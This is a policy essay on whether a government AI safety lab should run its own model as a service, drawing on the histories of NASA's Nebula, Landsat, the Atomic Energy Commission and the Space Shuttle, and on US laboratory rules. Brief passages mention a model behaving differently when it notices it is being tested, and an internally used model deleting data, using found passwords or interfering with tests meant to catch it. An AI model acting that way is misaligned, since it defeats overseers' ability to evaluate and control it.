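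Nebula's and Amazon's processors were as fast as those in Pleiades, NASA's main supercomputer. But when several machines had to exchange data to work on one problem, Nebula's network was so slow that Little called its effect "crippling". Repairs during the test improved the network considerably, but it still performed much worse than Amazon's, which was only marginally acceptable. Microsoft's cloud had similar delays and ran only Windows.

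Users also much preferred Amazon. NASA had planned for a review board to decide whether Nebula should enter a second stage as part of its supercomputing service, but cancelled the review because the evidence against Nebula was overwhelming. The inspector general also says the commercial clouds were more reliable and cost-effective and had better technical support.

The test left out data storage and concentrated on scientific computing, which was harder than the web hosting for which the Ames team had first wanted a cloud. NASA's own supercomputers also outperformed both Nebula and Amazon on the heaviest scientific work. Little still thought a small NASA cloud would be useful for experimenting with software and hardware that companies did not offer. The results were a much stronger argument against using Nebula as a daily service than against using it as a research tool.

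In February 2012 Williams still said that NASA supported Nebula at every level, "from the NASA Administrator to the stock room". NASA shut Nebula down in April. NASA Watch's *NASA Moving On From OpenStack, Embraces Commercial Cloud* reports that in May the agency announced it would develop less software and become a "smart consumer" of commercial clouds. A month later NASA's *IT Reform at the National Aeronautics and Space Administration* (2012) put the saving from moving its web services to Amazon at almost $1 million a year.

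Nebula's software did much better than the service itself. In July 2010 NASA and Rackspace combined their code in OpenStack, a free program for running clouds, and by 2012 about 150 companies had joined the project. Rackspace then began moving the project to an independent non-profit, so NASA could close Nebula without losing most of what the team had invented.

Buying from companies also caused problems. The inspector general reviewed five of NASA's commercial cloud contracts and found that none came close to recommended practice. None covered privacy or how data should be kept and destroyed. One service, which supported more than 100 NASA websites, had run for over two years without proper security approval. A government that closes a lab's service, as the Air Force did with NIPRGPT, still needs people who can manage the replacement.

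### What made a handover work

A clean handover seems to need a willing operator, continuing funding, and technology stable enough for others to run. The table applies these conditions to the five transfers. It leaves out Nebula because NASA closed it and moved to other suppliers instead of finding a new operator.

| Transfer | Operator | Money | Technology | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPANET to the defence agency, 1975 | Already ran military communications | Monthly charges to sponsors | Same switches and engineers | Worked, though expansion was slow |
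| Landsat to NOAA, 1983 | The president assigned it the job | No secure funds for later satellites | New satellite design, launched in 1982 | NOAA passed operations on within three years |
| Landsat to EOSAT, 1985 | Wanted the business | Low sales and late subsidies | Working satellites with no replacement ready | Government took the programme back |
| NSFNET to commercial networks, 1995 | Several companies competed for customers | Customers' fees and temporary federal help | Equipment changed, but shared standards stayed | Worked; networks moved up to four months late, but the backbone closed on the planned date |
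| Landsat to the Geological Survey, from Landsat 7 | Had served the users for decades | Annual government funding | NASA tests each satellite before transfer | Still in place |

Willingness and money separate the good transfers from the bad ones fairly well, but stability does so less clearly. NSFNET's lines became about 800 times faster in roughly five years, from 56,000 to 45 million bits per second. A handover was still possible because the networks all used the same basic rules for exchanging data, so a university could change its supplier without replacing all its computers.

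NSF also set a date it could not easily move, which may have mattered as much as anything in the table. Regional networks missed the October deadline when doing so had no consequences, but most left once Merit sent final notices. Williams similarly concluded from Nebula that people should not underestimate the effort of turning an experiment into an accepted service. Someone has to do that work before the lab's staff can leave.

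Five transfers are too few to test three conditions properly, and they are not a fair sample. Historians write about ARPANET because it grew into the Internet. Nebula attracted attention because its software spread and auditors had to account for $19.7 million. ARPA and NASA built many other systems that only researchers used, and hardly anyone has written about those. The famous cases can show how a handover succeeds or fails, but not how often a research system attracts outside users.

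They probably also leave out small services that research bodies kept. Williams mentions that NASA ran one of the Internet's 13 root servers, which help computers worldwide find the right address for any website. Few people notice this service. A fairer estimate would start with a list of everything one laboratory built in a decade, then count how many of those systems gained outside users and record who was running each of them ten years later.

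### Could a lab hand over a model that keeps changing?

A language model partly meets the stability condition. Most models take and return text, so an operator can connect a new one to existing software without much trouble. But a retrained model may answer the same question differently, refuse different requests or have new weaknesses, so each department would have to repeat its checks before relying on it.

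Landsat is the best precedent for repeated handovers. NASA launched Landsat 8 in February 2013 and tested it for about three and a half months before the US Geological Survey took over. That delay is reasonable for satellites launched many years apart, but Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 less than three months after Mythos 5. A lab that replaced its model that quickly and spent three and a half months on each handover would start the next one before finishing the last.

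A safety lab probably wouldn't retrain that often, because it would have to pay for each run and one model might keep its researchers busy for a year or two. It could also hand over one version and let the operator keep it. For drafting letters, an older model would be good enough for quite a long time. The operator would still need engineers who could fix security problems, and the people who had trained the model would be best qualified to do that. They could move to the operator, in which case the lab would lose some of its best staff, or stay at the lab and keep getting requests for help.

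Paying for the replacement model is likely to be the harder problem. In the 1980s Landsat's operators could usually find enough money to run the satellites they had, but not to build new ones. Training the next model is the equivalent of building the next satellite. If the government gives the operator a budget only for computing and support, the operator will have to ask the lab for its next model. The lab would have handed over user support but would still be a supplier, and officials would have opinions about what it should train.

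## What would deployment do to a lab's safety research?

If nobody else takes over a lab's model, the lab has to serve the users itself or turn them away. No safety lab has yet run a frontier model for outsiders, so the evidence on how doing so affects research comes mostly from other fields. Two American agencies are especially useful examples because historians and official inquiries later examined their records in detail.

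### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, mainly to make nuclear weapons. In 1954 it told the AEC to promote commercial nuclear power and to regulate its safety. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) describes what followed. Walker was the historian of the agency that later took over the regulation, and had full access to the records.

The AEC also paid for research on reactor safety. By 1966 its experts had realised that the building around a reactor might not hold a melted core. Safety therefore depended heavily on emergency cooling reaching the fuel in time if a pipe broke and the normal cooling water escaped.

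The AEC's regulatory staff needed the answer to decide on licences, but a different division, under Milton Shaw, controlled the research money. Shaw's superiors and the responsible committee in Congress most wanted a breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. When the White House held budgets down, Shaw cut safety research on ordinary water-cooled reactors and spent more on it for the breeder. Safety research spending on the ordinary reactors fell from over $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971, although these were the reactors companies were building. A lab with its own service could do something similar by moving its testers from the companies' current models to its own next one.

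The White House budget office also asked why safety research should keep growing when the AEC was licensing so many reactors it had judged safe. A lab that lets 100,000 officials use its model should expect the same question from the treasury.

In late 1970 researchers in Idaho ran four small tests of emergency cooling. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The result did not show that real plants would fail, because the test core was nine inches long, against 144 in a power reactor, and the equipment had one cooling loop instead of two to four. But nobody had predicted the water loss. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public. When that failed, it issued interim safety rules in June 1971, before its task force had finished work. Walker thinks it hurried mainly for political reasons. More than 50 plant applications were under review,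 and President Nixon had just endorsed the breeder reactor.

The critics had good sources. In July 1971 the Union of Concerned Scientists reported that emergency cooling was "likely to fail" in such an accident and called for a halt to new operating licences. Researchers at Oak Ridge, an AEC laboratory, privately doubted that the new temperature limit would always protect the fuel's metal casing. According to *ECCS Integrity Questioned*, a history of this research, *Science* magazine carried allegations that Shaw's division had diverted safety money to the breeder and forbidden safety researchers to contact the regulatory staff directly. Rofer (2015), in *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, adds that some scientists whose work the AEC had cut took their concerns to outside groups.

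By 1974, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that promoting it and regulating it should be the jobs of different agencies, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over regulation. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The commission and a separate energy research agency opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

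The conflict of interest explains only part of this. The main test reactor was also delayed by a weak contractor, a redesign and strict quality standards. When it ran, its results suggested that the AEC's final rules had left a fair safety margin. The AEC therefore lost the public's trust over reactors that were probably safer than its harshest critics believed. A lab could lose its reputation in the same way even if its model worked well.

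### A lab that tests its own model

AISI has tried to avoid this kind of conflict. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The New York Times reported that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. If AISI deployed its own model, the whole institute would have a stake in one of the products it tests, and it could not sell that stake as Hogarth did.

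AISI also shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. When it publishes nothing about a flaw in a company's model, outsiders can reasonably assume AISI is giving the company time to fix the flaw. They would find it much harder to interpret AISI's silence about its own model.

Suppose a lab's testers discover that a model occasionally reveals one official's confidential text to another. They would tell the developer that day if the model came from a company. But if their own lab made it, reporting the flaw could mean switching off a tool that 50,000 people use and a minister has just praised. Most researchers would still report it, but their managers would have a reason to ask for another test first.

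This conflict would be milder than the AEC's, because AISI cannot license or ban anything. But its findings still influence which faults companies fix, and might influence which models departments buy. Readers would have less reason to trust a safety comparison that included the lab's own model.

The lab could put testing and deployment in separate teams, but the testing team would need its own money, its own chips and the right to publish. The AEC had separate teams, and this didn't help much because the regulatory staff depended on Shaw's division for experiments. Having another body test the lab's model would be better still.

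### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle first flew in April 1981. On 4 July 1982, at the end of its fourth flight, President Reagan announced that it would be "fully operational" from the next one. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives two reasons for the hurry. NASA wanted approval for a space station, which would not move forward while the Shuttle was still officially in development. NASA also faced competition from Ariane, a European rocket, and was offering commercial launches for $42 million, less than a third of what they cost. In the board's view, the Shuttle was still in early flight tests.

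On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch because a seal in a booster rocket had failed. All seven crew members died. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate, found that NASA had been trying to run a regular service with the staff and equipment of a test programme. NASA had flown nine missions in 1985, planned 15 for 1986 and wanted to reach 24 a year by 1990. It had about 65% of the spare parts it needed, and technicians had taken 45 parts from other Shuttles to get Challenger ready. Some contract staff were working 72 hours a week or more.

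Customers took up a lot of NASA's time. When one satellite owner asked for a later launch, NASA had to change the cargo on four flights. Harold Draughon, who managed mission planning, spent over half his time on minor late additions. He told the commission that he was working on chicken eggs instead of the rocket stages that carry satellites to higher orbits.

NASA flew the Shuttle too often for engineers to learn from one flight before the next. It held the main safety review for Challenger's last flight while the previous mission was still in orbit. Four days after the review, inspectors finished examining that mission's boosters and found erosion in the same kind of seal that later failed on Challenger. A lab that updates its model every few weeks could similarly release a new version before anyone has studied how the last one failed.

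The commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for a launch that day. The pressure had built over several years, from promises to customers and from NASA's own reluctance to turn down a challenge. According to NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, the commission also recommended that the country avoid relying on a single launcher, a reliance that had put NASA under "relentless pressure" to fly more often. Similarly, a lab could switch its model off much more easily if officials had a second AI supplier.

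After the accident, NASA stopped describing the Shuttle as operational in the way an airliner is. Richard Truly, who ran its space flight programme, wanted to treat the Shuttle as a test programme "even many years into the future". But the International Space Station came to depend on the Shuttle for crews and parts, so NASA kept planning as if launches would be on time. Over the decade before 2003, the Shuttle's budget also lost 40% of its purchasing power.

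Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing another seven people. The organisational causes listed by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board included schedule pressure, years of tight budgets and "mischaracterizations of the Shuttle as operational rather than developmental".

NASA had mostly dropped the word "operational" by then, but that made little difference while a space station needed deliveries. Likewise, a lab can't protect its research just by calling a large service a pilot. The comparison is limited because a bad answer from a chatbot rarely kills anyone, and a lab can keep an old model running while it studies a new one. But the lab's engineers would have the same problem as NASA's if they had to keep a service running while investigating its faults.

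### How many chips would a service take?

Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer with 5,448 chips, can serve as a reference point for a rough estimate. Models read and write text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word.

DeepSeek has published figures for one day's service in February 2025. It used an average of 226.75 machines with eight chips each, or 1,814 chips, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. That day its models read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion, or about 1,070 written tokens per chip per second. Its chips were of the same generation as Isambard-AI's. A lab would probably be less efficient than a company that serves millions of people, so the estimate uses about half that speed. The other assumptions are guesses:

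- The service covers 500,000 officials, which is roughly the whole British civil service.
- Each official makes 20 requests per working day.
- Each request has about 2,000 tokens of input and gets a 500-token answer.
- A fifth of the day's requests come in the busiest hour.
- Each chip writes 500 tokens per second, including the time it spends reading the input.

The officials would make 10 million requests a day and receive 5 billion tokens in response. In the busiest hour, the service would have to generate 1 billion tokens, or about 278,000 per second. At 500 tokens per second per chip, that would take 556 chips, about a tenth of Isambard-AI.

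| Use | Tokens written per day | Chips needed | Share of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with 20,000 officials, short answers | 0.2 billion | 22 | 0.4% |
| All officials, short answers | 5 billion | 556 | 10% |
| The same, plus agents writing 100,000 tokens a day for one official in ten | 10 billion | 1,111 | 20% |
| All officials, with 5,000 tokens per request because the model reasons at length first | 50 billion | 5,556 | 102% |

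Output length matters most. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, so the last row is quite realistic if officials use such a model for everything. The agent row is the least certain. In long agent sessions the input grows with every step, though the service can reuse most of it from memory, as SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* explains. No row includes spare chips for breakdowns.

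The money would be less of a problem than the chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed, 556 chips cost about $9.7 million (roughly £7 million) a year, or about a ninth of AISI's annual funding. Running them for a year uses 4.9 million chip-hours, about 1.7 times what DeepSeek reported using to train V3. According to the University of Bristol, AISI has used Isambard-AI for its own experiments, including a study of data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data) with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. If a lab had a fifth of the machine, a service that took a tenth of the machine would use half the lab's share.

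The lab could recover some of this time by giving the chips back to researchers at night and at weekends. If officials needed them for only 50 hours a week, the service would use about 1.4 million chip-hours a year.

The service would be cheaper to run on newer chips than on Isambard-AI. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of a million tokens at $1.19 on the H100, a chip from Isambard-AI's generation, and $0.08 on a newer system, at the same speed for the user. A government that wants to serve all its officials should therefore buy or rent newer chips and leave Isambard-AI to the researchers. A finance ministry might still prefer Isambard-AI because it has already paid for the machine.

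### Staff, security and legal work

Staffing could limit the lab more than chips. Suppose one official in a hundred needs help each month and each case takes 20 minutes. That is about 1,670 hours of work a month, enough for 13 full-time staff. Keeping two engineers on duty around the clock would take about 11 more. With perhaps eight people on security and six on data protection, records and complaints, the service would need 38 people, compared with AISI's technical staff of just over 100. The figures of eight and six are guesses, and a contractor could do some of the work.

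These jobs might not appeal to AISI's researchers. Apart from senior leaders, they earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to work at AISI. Researchers who made that choice to study dangerous models might soon leave if they had to support users instead. New staff could support the users, but the people who trained the model would still have to help fix its harder faults.

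Deployment also makes security harder. A lab can keep a research model on machines not connected to other departments, but a deployed model has to accept requests from all of them. Anyone who broke into an official's account could then query the model and might find a way to reach its weights.

Data law would limit what the researchers learned from running the model. Officials' requests to the model would include personal details, draft policies and commercial secrets. The lab would need a legal basis for reading them, rules on how long to keep them and someone to answer freedom of information requests. If lawyers decided that researchers could see only totals and error counts, the lab would be running a service without the data that might have justified it.

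### The case for deployment

The best research argument for deployment is that real use reveals failures that tests miss. The Rogers Commission made this point about the Shuttle, and complained that NASA was flying too often to use what it learned from each flight. The argument is stronger for AI than for rockets because a model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently, a possibility that AISI already studies. Officials' everyday use of the model would give researchers a much better idea of how it behaves outside tests.

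A trial with relatively few officials can find fairly rare failures. If a failure happens once in every N requests, a lab needs about 3N requests for a 95% chance of seeing it. For a failure that happens once in 100,000 requests, that means 300,000 requests, which 1,000 officials making 20 requests each per day would produce in 15 working days. The same trial would need 150 working days for a one-in-a-million failure, while a service for all officials would probably produce such a failure within a day.

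But someone has to notice the failure. Reading 300,000 requests at one minute each would take 5,000 hours, or about a year's work for three people. Software could pick out suspicious cases, but it would tend to miss kinds of failure that nobody had thought of. A full service would produce far more requests than a lab could read, so it would add little to the search for failures.

A small trial would probably miss problems that appear only when a whole government relies on one model, such as several departments copying the same error or officials getting out of the habit of checking its work. Volunteers may also be more careful than the colleagues who would use the model later.

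Data-sharing could fill much of this gap. Many government officials already use commercial AI, and governments could require suppliers to give a safety lab reports of failures and samples of real requests, with private details removed. This data would cover far more people than a lab's trial. But the lab could not trace a failure in a company's model to its cause, as it could with its own model. That is a good reason to run a trial, but not to continue it after the experiment ends.

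Running a system also builds skill. Engineers who have dealt with an outage or a break-in know things that are hard to learn from papers, and a government needs such people when it plans for AI incidents. The Air Force says that data from NIPRGPT helped it set requirements for later systems. A safety lab could get much of this experience from a six-month trial of its own, or from a six-month staff loan to a company or the government's digital service.

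Supporters of deployment can also argue that a visibly useful tool would protect the lab's budget. Reagan did back the space station in January 1984, about eighteen months after declaring the Shuttle operational. But the AEC's political support went mainly to the breeder reactor, and its research on ordinary reactors shrank. A popular chatbot might protect the lab's total budget while safety research lost money and staff, particularly if the chatbot and the research competed for the same people, as in the multitask model. A small trial would have little effect on the budget.

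Another argument is that the public should have an alternative to companies. Andy Hazell, who works at the centre that runs Isambard-AI, wrote for the University of Bristol that "if you rent your AI from abroad, someone else holds the off switch." Hazell wants Britain to be an "AI maker, not AI taker". Narayan, the AI minister, has argued more modestly that sovereignty means having enough leverage for Britain to make its own choices without owning every part of the technology. Oliver Ilott, who now heads the government's AI Taskforce, said in June 2026 that he wanted Britain to be the easiest country in which to deploy overseas models.

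A public alternative has to be a service people can use, which a trial or a data-sharing agreement can't provide. But the safety lab doesn't have to supply it. The government's digital service or a university could run a public model, as Swisscom and Public AI do with Apertus in Switzerland, and the lab could test it alongside commercial models. People who want public AI because they distrust companies' assurances should also want an independent check of the public model.

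The case for the lab deploying its own model is strongest if that model is clearly safer than the ones officials already use. An outside body should confirm this, since the lab would otherwise be judging its own work. Even then, the lab could hand the model to an operator and publish its methods for companies to use. If even one large company used them, they would protect far more people than a service for civil servants would.

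### Keeping the model internal

A lab that decides against deployment still has a powerful model on its computers. Thieves could steal the weights. A researcher could misuse the model, especially a version without safeguards. A model allowed to write code or run experiments by itself could delete data, use passwords it finds or interfere with tests meant to catch it misbehaving. Researchers who rely on the model to analyse results could also publish its mistakes.

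An internal model also draws fewer complaints. A hundred researchers who know the model well will work around faults that a tax officer would report on the first day. Outsiders may never hear about serious faults, and the AEC's handling of its cooling tests shows what managers may do with bad results they can keep private.

The lab therefore needs some of the practices of a well-run service even if it has no outside users. It should log what the model does, limit which systems the model can reach, and have someone on call who can shut the model down. Inspectors from outside the lab should be able to see the logs and the failed tests.

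## Which rules keep a research body from becoming a service provider?

A government that wants its lab's model to stay internal has to limit what the lab may do for other people, because logs and inspectors only make the model safer. The United States has long set such limits on its federally funded research and development centres. Universities, companies or non-profits run these laboratories and advisory bodies under contract, but the centres depend on federal money. They include all but one of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, counts 41 centres, which did more than $31 billion of federal research in 2024.

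AISI and CAISI are not centres of this kind, because both are part of government. But a new American lab might well be one. Many federal limits on pay and hiring don't apply to contractors, which would help a lab recruit AI researchers. CAISI's parent, NIST, also already sponsors one centre.

### A written purpose and a ban on competing

The basic rule is *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook. These centres get access to sensitive government and company data that an ordinary contractor would not see. In return, they must stay independent, avoid conflicts of interest and not use their access to compete with private firms. They may work for agencies other than their sponsor (the agency responsible for them) only when private firms don't offer the work.

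A companion rule, *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements*, requires a written agreement that states the centre's purpose and whether it may accept outside work. The agreement lasts up to five years, and the sponsor can renew it after a review.

*FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite that followed an executive order of April 2025, replaces the older wording that competing with firms is "not the Government's intent" with a rule that centres "must not" do it. GSA has adopted the rewrite through a class deviation, an approved departure from the standing regulation. Under the new text, a sponsor that wants to change a centre's basic purpose must normally give at least 90 days' public notice, invite comments and get approval from the head of the agency.

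The ban on competing would block the most likely kind of drift, in which a safety lab offers an office assistant to other departments, because companies already sell such assistants. But the rule has two gaps. Work for the sponsor is not outside work, so if the Commerce Department sponsored the lab, the department's staff could become its first users. The rewrite also lets a centre take work that fits its purpose, its general scope or its "special competency", and a lab that has trained a frontier model is competent to run it. A sponsor could close both gaps by writing into the agreement that the lab may not supply AI for anyone's routine work, including the sponsor's.

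Reviews every five years are a fairly weak check. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. It may have deserved every renewal, but a sponsor that has relied on a laboratory for sixty years is poorly placed to judge whether it still needs the laboratory. The rules also allow a centre's work to change considerably. Gallo reports that basic research fell from 38% of the centres' federally funded work in 2007 to 21% in 2024, while applied research rose from 25% to 40%. The sponsors presumably wanted this, so it isn't drift in the strict sense, but it does mean that a centre can move a long way towards practical work without competing with anyone.

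### The Energy Department's four tests

The Energy Department has more detailed rules for its laboratories. Under the Department of Energy's *Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026), an order from August, a federal official must certify four things before a laboratory works for another agency:

- The work fits the missions of the department and the laboratory.
- It will not harm the department's own programmes there.
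- It will not put the laboratory in direct competition with American firms.
- It will not create a harmful future burden on the department's resources.

A companion order, the Department of Energy's *Non-Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026), applies the first three tests to work for companies, states and other outsiders. Officials also approve a yearly level of outside work for each laboratory. According to Gallo, each of the department's science laboratories needs an in-depth review if its outside work exceeds 20% of its operating budget.

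The fourth test would be the most useful one for a safety lab. A pilot for 20,000 officials needs very few chips, but those users will expect support the following year. An official who took the test seriously would have to ask who would pay for that support.

However, the federal order exempts products and services that the department regularly sells at set rates, such as isotopes. A new experiment for another agency therefore has to pass four tests that don't apply to an established service with a price list. A safety lab's rules should instead get stricter as a service becomes routine.

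Auditors have repeatedly found that the rules were better than the oversight of them. GAO reported that outside work grew from $725 million in 1980 to $2.2 billion in 1987. GAO's *Energy Management* (1989) found that the policies generally followed the law but that field offices applied them inconsistently. A follow-up audit, GAO's *Energy Management* (1993), found that oversight had improved.

Twenty years later, GAO's *National Laboratories* (2013) found the problem again in a programme with more than 6,500 projects in 2012. At 8 of the 17 laboratories, federal officials had let the laboratory decide whether its own projects passed the tests and had approved them without checking, although the department's rules forbade this. The department had also stopped producing its annual report on outside work.

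The department eventually acted on four of GAO's six recommendations. It refused to restore the annual report or to measure whether outside work was meeting the programme's aims, the two changes that would have given outsiders the most information. Despite the lax checking, outside work fell from 17% of the laboratories' total in 2008 to about 13% in 2012.

Strict checking causes problems of its own. *Securing America's Future* (2015), by the Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories, found that the Department of Energy had policies to keep outside work in line with its missions, but approvals were slow, and a small job usually went through the same process as a multi-million-dollar one. The commission also found distrust on both sides. Laboratories that did not fully trust the department kept some of their actions secret and started new programmes "below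 the radar", and the department responded with tighter control. Tight control could also encourage secrecy at a safety lab, because researchers who need three signatures to lend a colleague an account may do it without asking.

Under the 2026 orders, an official can avoid the delays by approving a broad "master scope of work". The laboratory then decides which projects fall within it and tells the official in writing. This lets laboratories make many of the judgements that GAO criticised them for making in 2013. It is a sensible response to slow approvals, but it makes the wording of the scope very important. A scope of "AI support for government" would allow almost any project, while "evaluation of models for these five agencies" would allow far fewer.

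### Putting the purpose into law

Ministers can change an agreement or an order themselves, but they need a legislative vote to change a statute. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 sets one such statutory limit. GAO notes that it lets the Energy Department's laboratories work for outsiders only if private facilities are inadequate. But a statute can also give ministers control, as the 1965 Act that widened Harwell's work did.

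A law governing a safety lab should state what the lab may not do as well as its purpose. It could ban the lab from supplying AI systems for routine use by anyone except its own research staff and approved researchers, and prevent ministers from lifting the ban on their own. The House bill on CAISI would be an obvious place for such a clause. AISI has no statute to amend, so Parliament would need to pass one.

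Legislators who think a ban is too strong could require a report and a delay. Under American law, several agency heads can't spend defence money on running a centre created since June 1986 until they have sent Congress a report on its purpose and waited 60 days. If a minister had to do the same before opening a lab's model to officials, the minister could still go ahead, but opponents would have two months to object.

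### Caps on users and end dates for pilots

Congress also limits the centres that work for the Pentagon. Every defence spending bill since 1993 has banned new ones, and Congress sets a yearly cap on the staff time that existing ones can spend on defence work. Defence officials told GAO in 2018 that demand was much greater than the cap allowed and that they had to postpone work to later years. This is good evidence that the cap restricts the centres' defence work. But the cap doesn't cover work for other agencies, so a centre that reaches its limit can still grow by doing more of that work.

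A safety lab would need to cap both the number of people it serves and the computing it uses. On the earlier estimates, 1% of Isambard-AI's chips could give short answers to nearly 50,000 officials, so a limit on chips alone would permit a large service. The lab should count the people who receive answers rather than the accounts, because a single account could answer questions for a whole benefits website. A cap of 1,000 people would still allow a trial large enough to find fairly rare failures. NSFNET's acceptable use policy restricted purposes instead of numbers, and compliance proved hard to check.

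An end date is an easy rule to write, but it can easily be extended. In February 2012 the Energy Department began a three-year pilot that let companies use eight laboratories on more convenient terms, under contracts called Agreements for Commercializing Technology. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Implementation of the Pilot Program* (2015) found that only four laboratories had used the agreements by May 2014, and that Pacific Northwest had 68 of the 73.

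Half of Pacific Northwest's agreements were for laboratory and analytical services. In 22 of them, it calibrated radiation-monitoring equipment that its clients needed for their ordinary operations. The auditors accepted managers' reply that access to the laboratories was itself a goal and that such services were within the pilot's scope, but they saw little in these agreements that would help anyone commercialise technology. The department had set no performance goals, and the post responsible for the pilot had been empty for about a year. The department still recommended extending the pilot from three years to five. The August 2026 order still lists these agreements as a category and exempts them from its four tests.

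To keep a pilot from becoming a permanent service, the lab should set the software to close every account on the final day unless someone approves an extension. Whoever requests the extension should have to publish the results so far and explain which research question remains open. The decision should belong to someone whose own staff don't use the tool. Users also need to know from the start what they will move to, because otherwise enforcing the end date will leave them without a replacement.

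### Protecting research money and chips

American laboratory directors have a fund for research that the laboratory itself chooses, financed by a charge on its other research and capped by Congress. Until 2006 the cap was 6% of the laboratory's budget. Congress then raised it to 8% but made the projects pay overheads out of it, and in 2014 it cut the cap back to 6% with the overheads still included. The 2015 commission calculated that, for a laboratory with overheads of 80%, the 2006 change, despite raising the cap, reduced the amount of such research that $1 million of budget could buy from $60,000 to about $45,000, and the 2014 change reduced it to about $33,000.

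A safety lab would need a minimum for research rather than a maximum like this fund's, but the accounting problem is the same. A promise to spend 60% of the budget on safety research guarantees much less research if the lab can count part of its help desk's costs as research overhead. The funder should instead set the minimum in researchers' working hours. It should also protect tests of companies' models separately, so that work on the lab's own model can't displace them. The Atomic Energy Commission, for example, kept paying for safety research but shifted much of it to the reactor it wanted to build.

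The rules should also reserve a fixed block of chips for research around the clock, rather than a share of total computing time. If officials used the whole machine for 50 office hours a week, researchers would still have the other 118 hours, and the lab could truthfully report that 70% of its computing went to research. But researchers could use the machine only at night and on weekends, and a long training run would have to stop every weekday morning.

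The laboratories' research fund also gives directors a reason to want outside work. Under the 2026 federal order, a laboratory can include a contribution to the fund in the overheads it charges other agencies. Each outside project can therefore bring in some money that the director is fairly free to spend, as in Migué and Bélanger's theory of the discretionary budget. A finance ministry could remove this incentive for a safety lab by taking back any surplus the lab earns from a service.

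### Counting users without rewarding them

If a funder rewards a lab for its number of users, the lab will look for users and may overcount them. Pacific Northwest reported that the commercialisation pilot had brought in 33 new clients, but the inspector general found that only 21 were new to the laboratory.

The 2015 commission wanted the Energy Department to pay laboratory contractors a fixed fee instead of incentive fees. This is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice for jobs where important work is hard to measure. A safety lab's funder could also ask a panel of outside scientists to judge the research.

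A rule about how to measure the lab's success can't stop a minister from praising a popular chatbot. If the rule goes so far that the funder counts nothing, the funder won't notice drift. The lab should publish its number of outside users next to its cap, as a routine operating figure, and nobody's budget or bonus should depend on that number going up.

### A separate body to run the service

At the National Energy Technology Laboratory, one director runs both research and services. Only about 10% of the laboratory's money pays for its own research, and the rest goes to outside contracts and programme management. The 2015 commission thought that this arrangement took the director's attention away from research, and that the laboratory had not consistently matched the best of the other national laboratories. It recommended putting research and services in separate units. The case is at best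 suggestive evidence that combining the two harms research, because this is also the only national laboratory that federal employees run directly, and the commission thought that this held it back too.

Britain already has a similar separation. An official who wants an AI tool can go to the Incubator for AI, part of the Government Digital Service, instead of AISI. Separate organisations also make it easier for the testers to criticise the product, as with the split of the Atomic Energy Commission.

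This protects AISI only if the delivery body works well. Dunlop points out that the Government Digital Service struggled to bring about digital change even from within the Cabinet Office, and expects the 2026 reorganisation to make coordination harder. If the incubator loses staff or influence, ministers may start asking AISI for tools. Funding the incubator properly is therefore one of the better ways to keep AISI in research.

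If the lab has a model that officials might one day use, the lab and the future operator should agree on a handover before anyone outside the lab gets an account. The agreement should name the operator and the transfer date, limit how many days of engineering support the lab must provide afterwards, and settle who pays for the next model. The lab should be free to close its own service on that date even if the operator isn't ready, because otherwise the operator could keep the lab running the service by being late.

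### Boards that guard the mission

An oversight board can catch small steps that no single rule forbids, but advice alone doesn't achieve much. The 2015 commission found that more than 50 reviews of the national laboratories over four decades had made much the same criticisms, and that none had led to comprehensive change.

The membership of the body that plans a laboratory's work also matters. In 2010 the Energy Department joined the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies in a council to plan how the laboratories could meet the technical needs of all four. The commission found the council less effective than its founders had intended. Even an effective council would have been a poor guard against mission creep, because three of its four members were the laboratories' customers.

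A safety lab's board should have no members from departments that might use the lab's model. The board should see the lab's user records and be able to publish its findings without permission. It also needs one real power, such as freezing new outside accounts until the minister replies publicly. The boards in the CERN for AI plan would be more independent than most, but politicians would still decide on major releases.

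### Can a funder's limits bind the funder?

Whoever writes these limits can usually remove them. On this view, the limits work only when nobody wants to break them, because a government that badly wants to deploy a lab's model is also the one most likely to repeal the cap, replace the board and extend the pilot.

A limit can still be useful if ministers are able to remove it. If they need a vote or a published reason to do so, someone has to take responsibility on a known date, and opponents get a chance to answer. The lab might still end up with 100,000 users, but through an open decision instead of drift. Some limits also last a long time. Congress has kept its ban on new defence centres since 1993, though it could have ended it in any year by leaving out one provision. But Congress was restraining the Pentagon, not itself. In Britain the ministers who set the limits might also want the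 tool, which is a good reason to give Parliament the final say.

This reply is weaker when a limit can be removed quietly. In 2016 the Energy Department ended its annual report on outside work by revising an internal order, without a vote. A law that caps a lab's users should therefore also require the lab to publish how many it has, so that ministers can't keep the cap but stop reporting whether the lab meets it.

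### Emergencies

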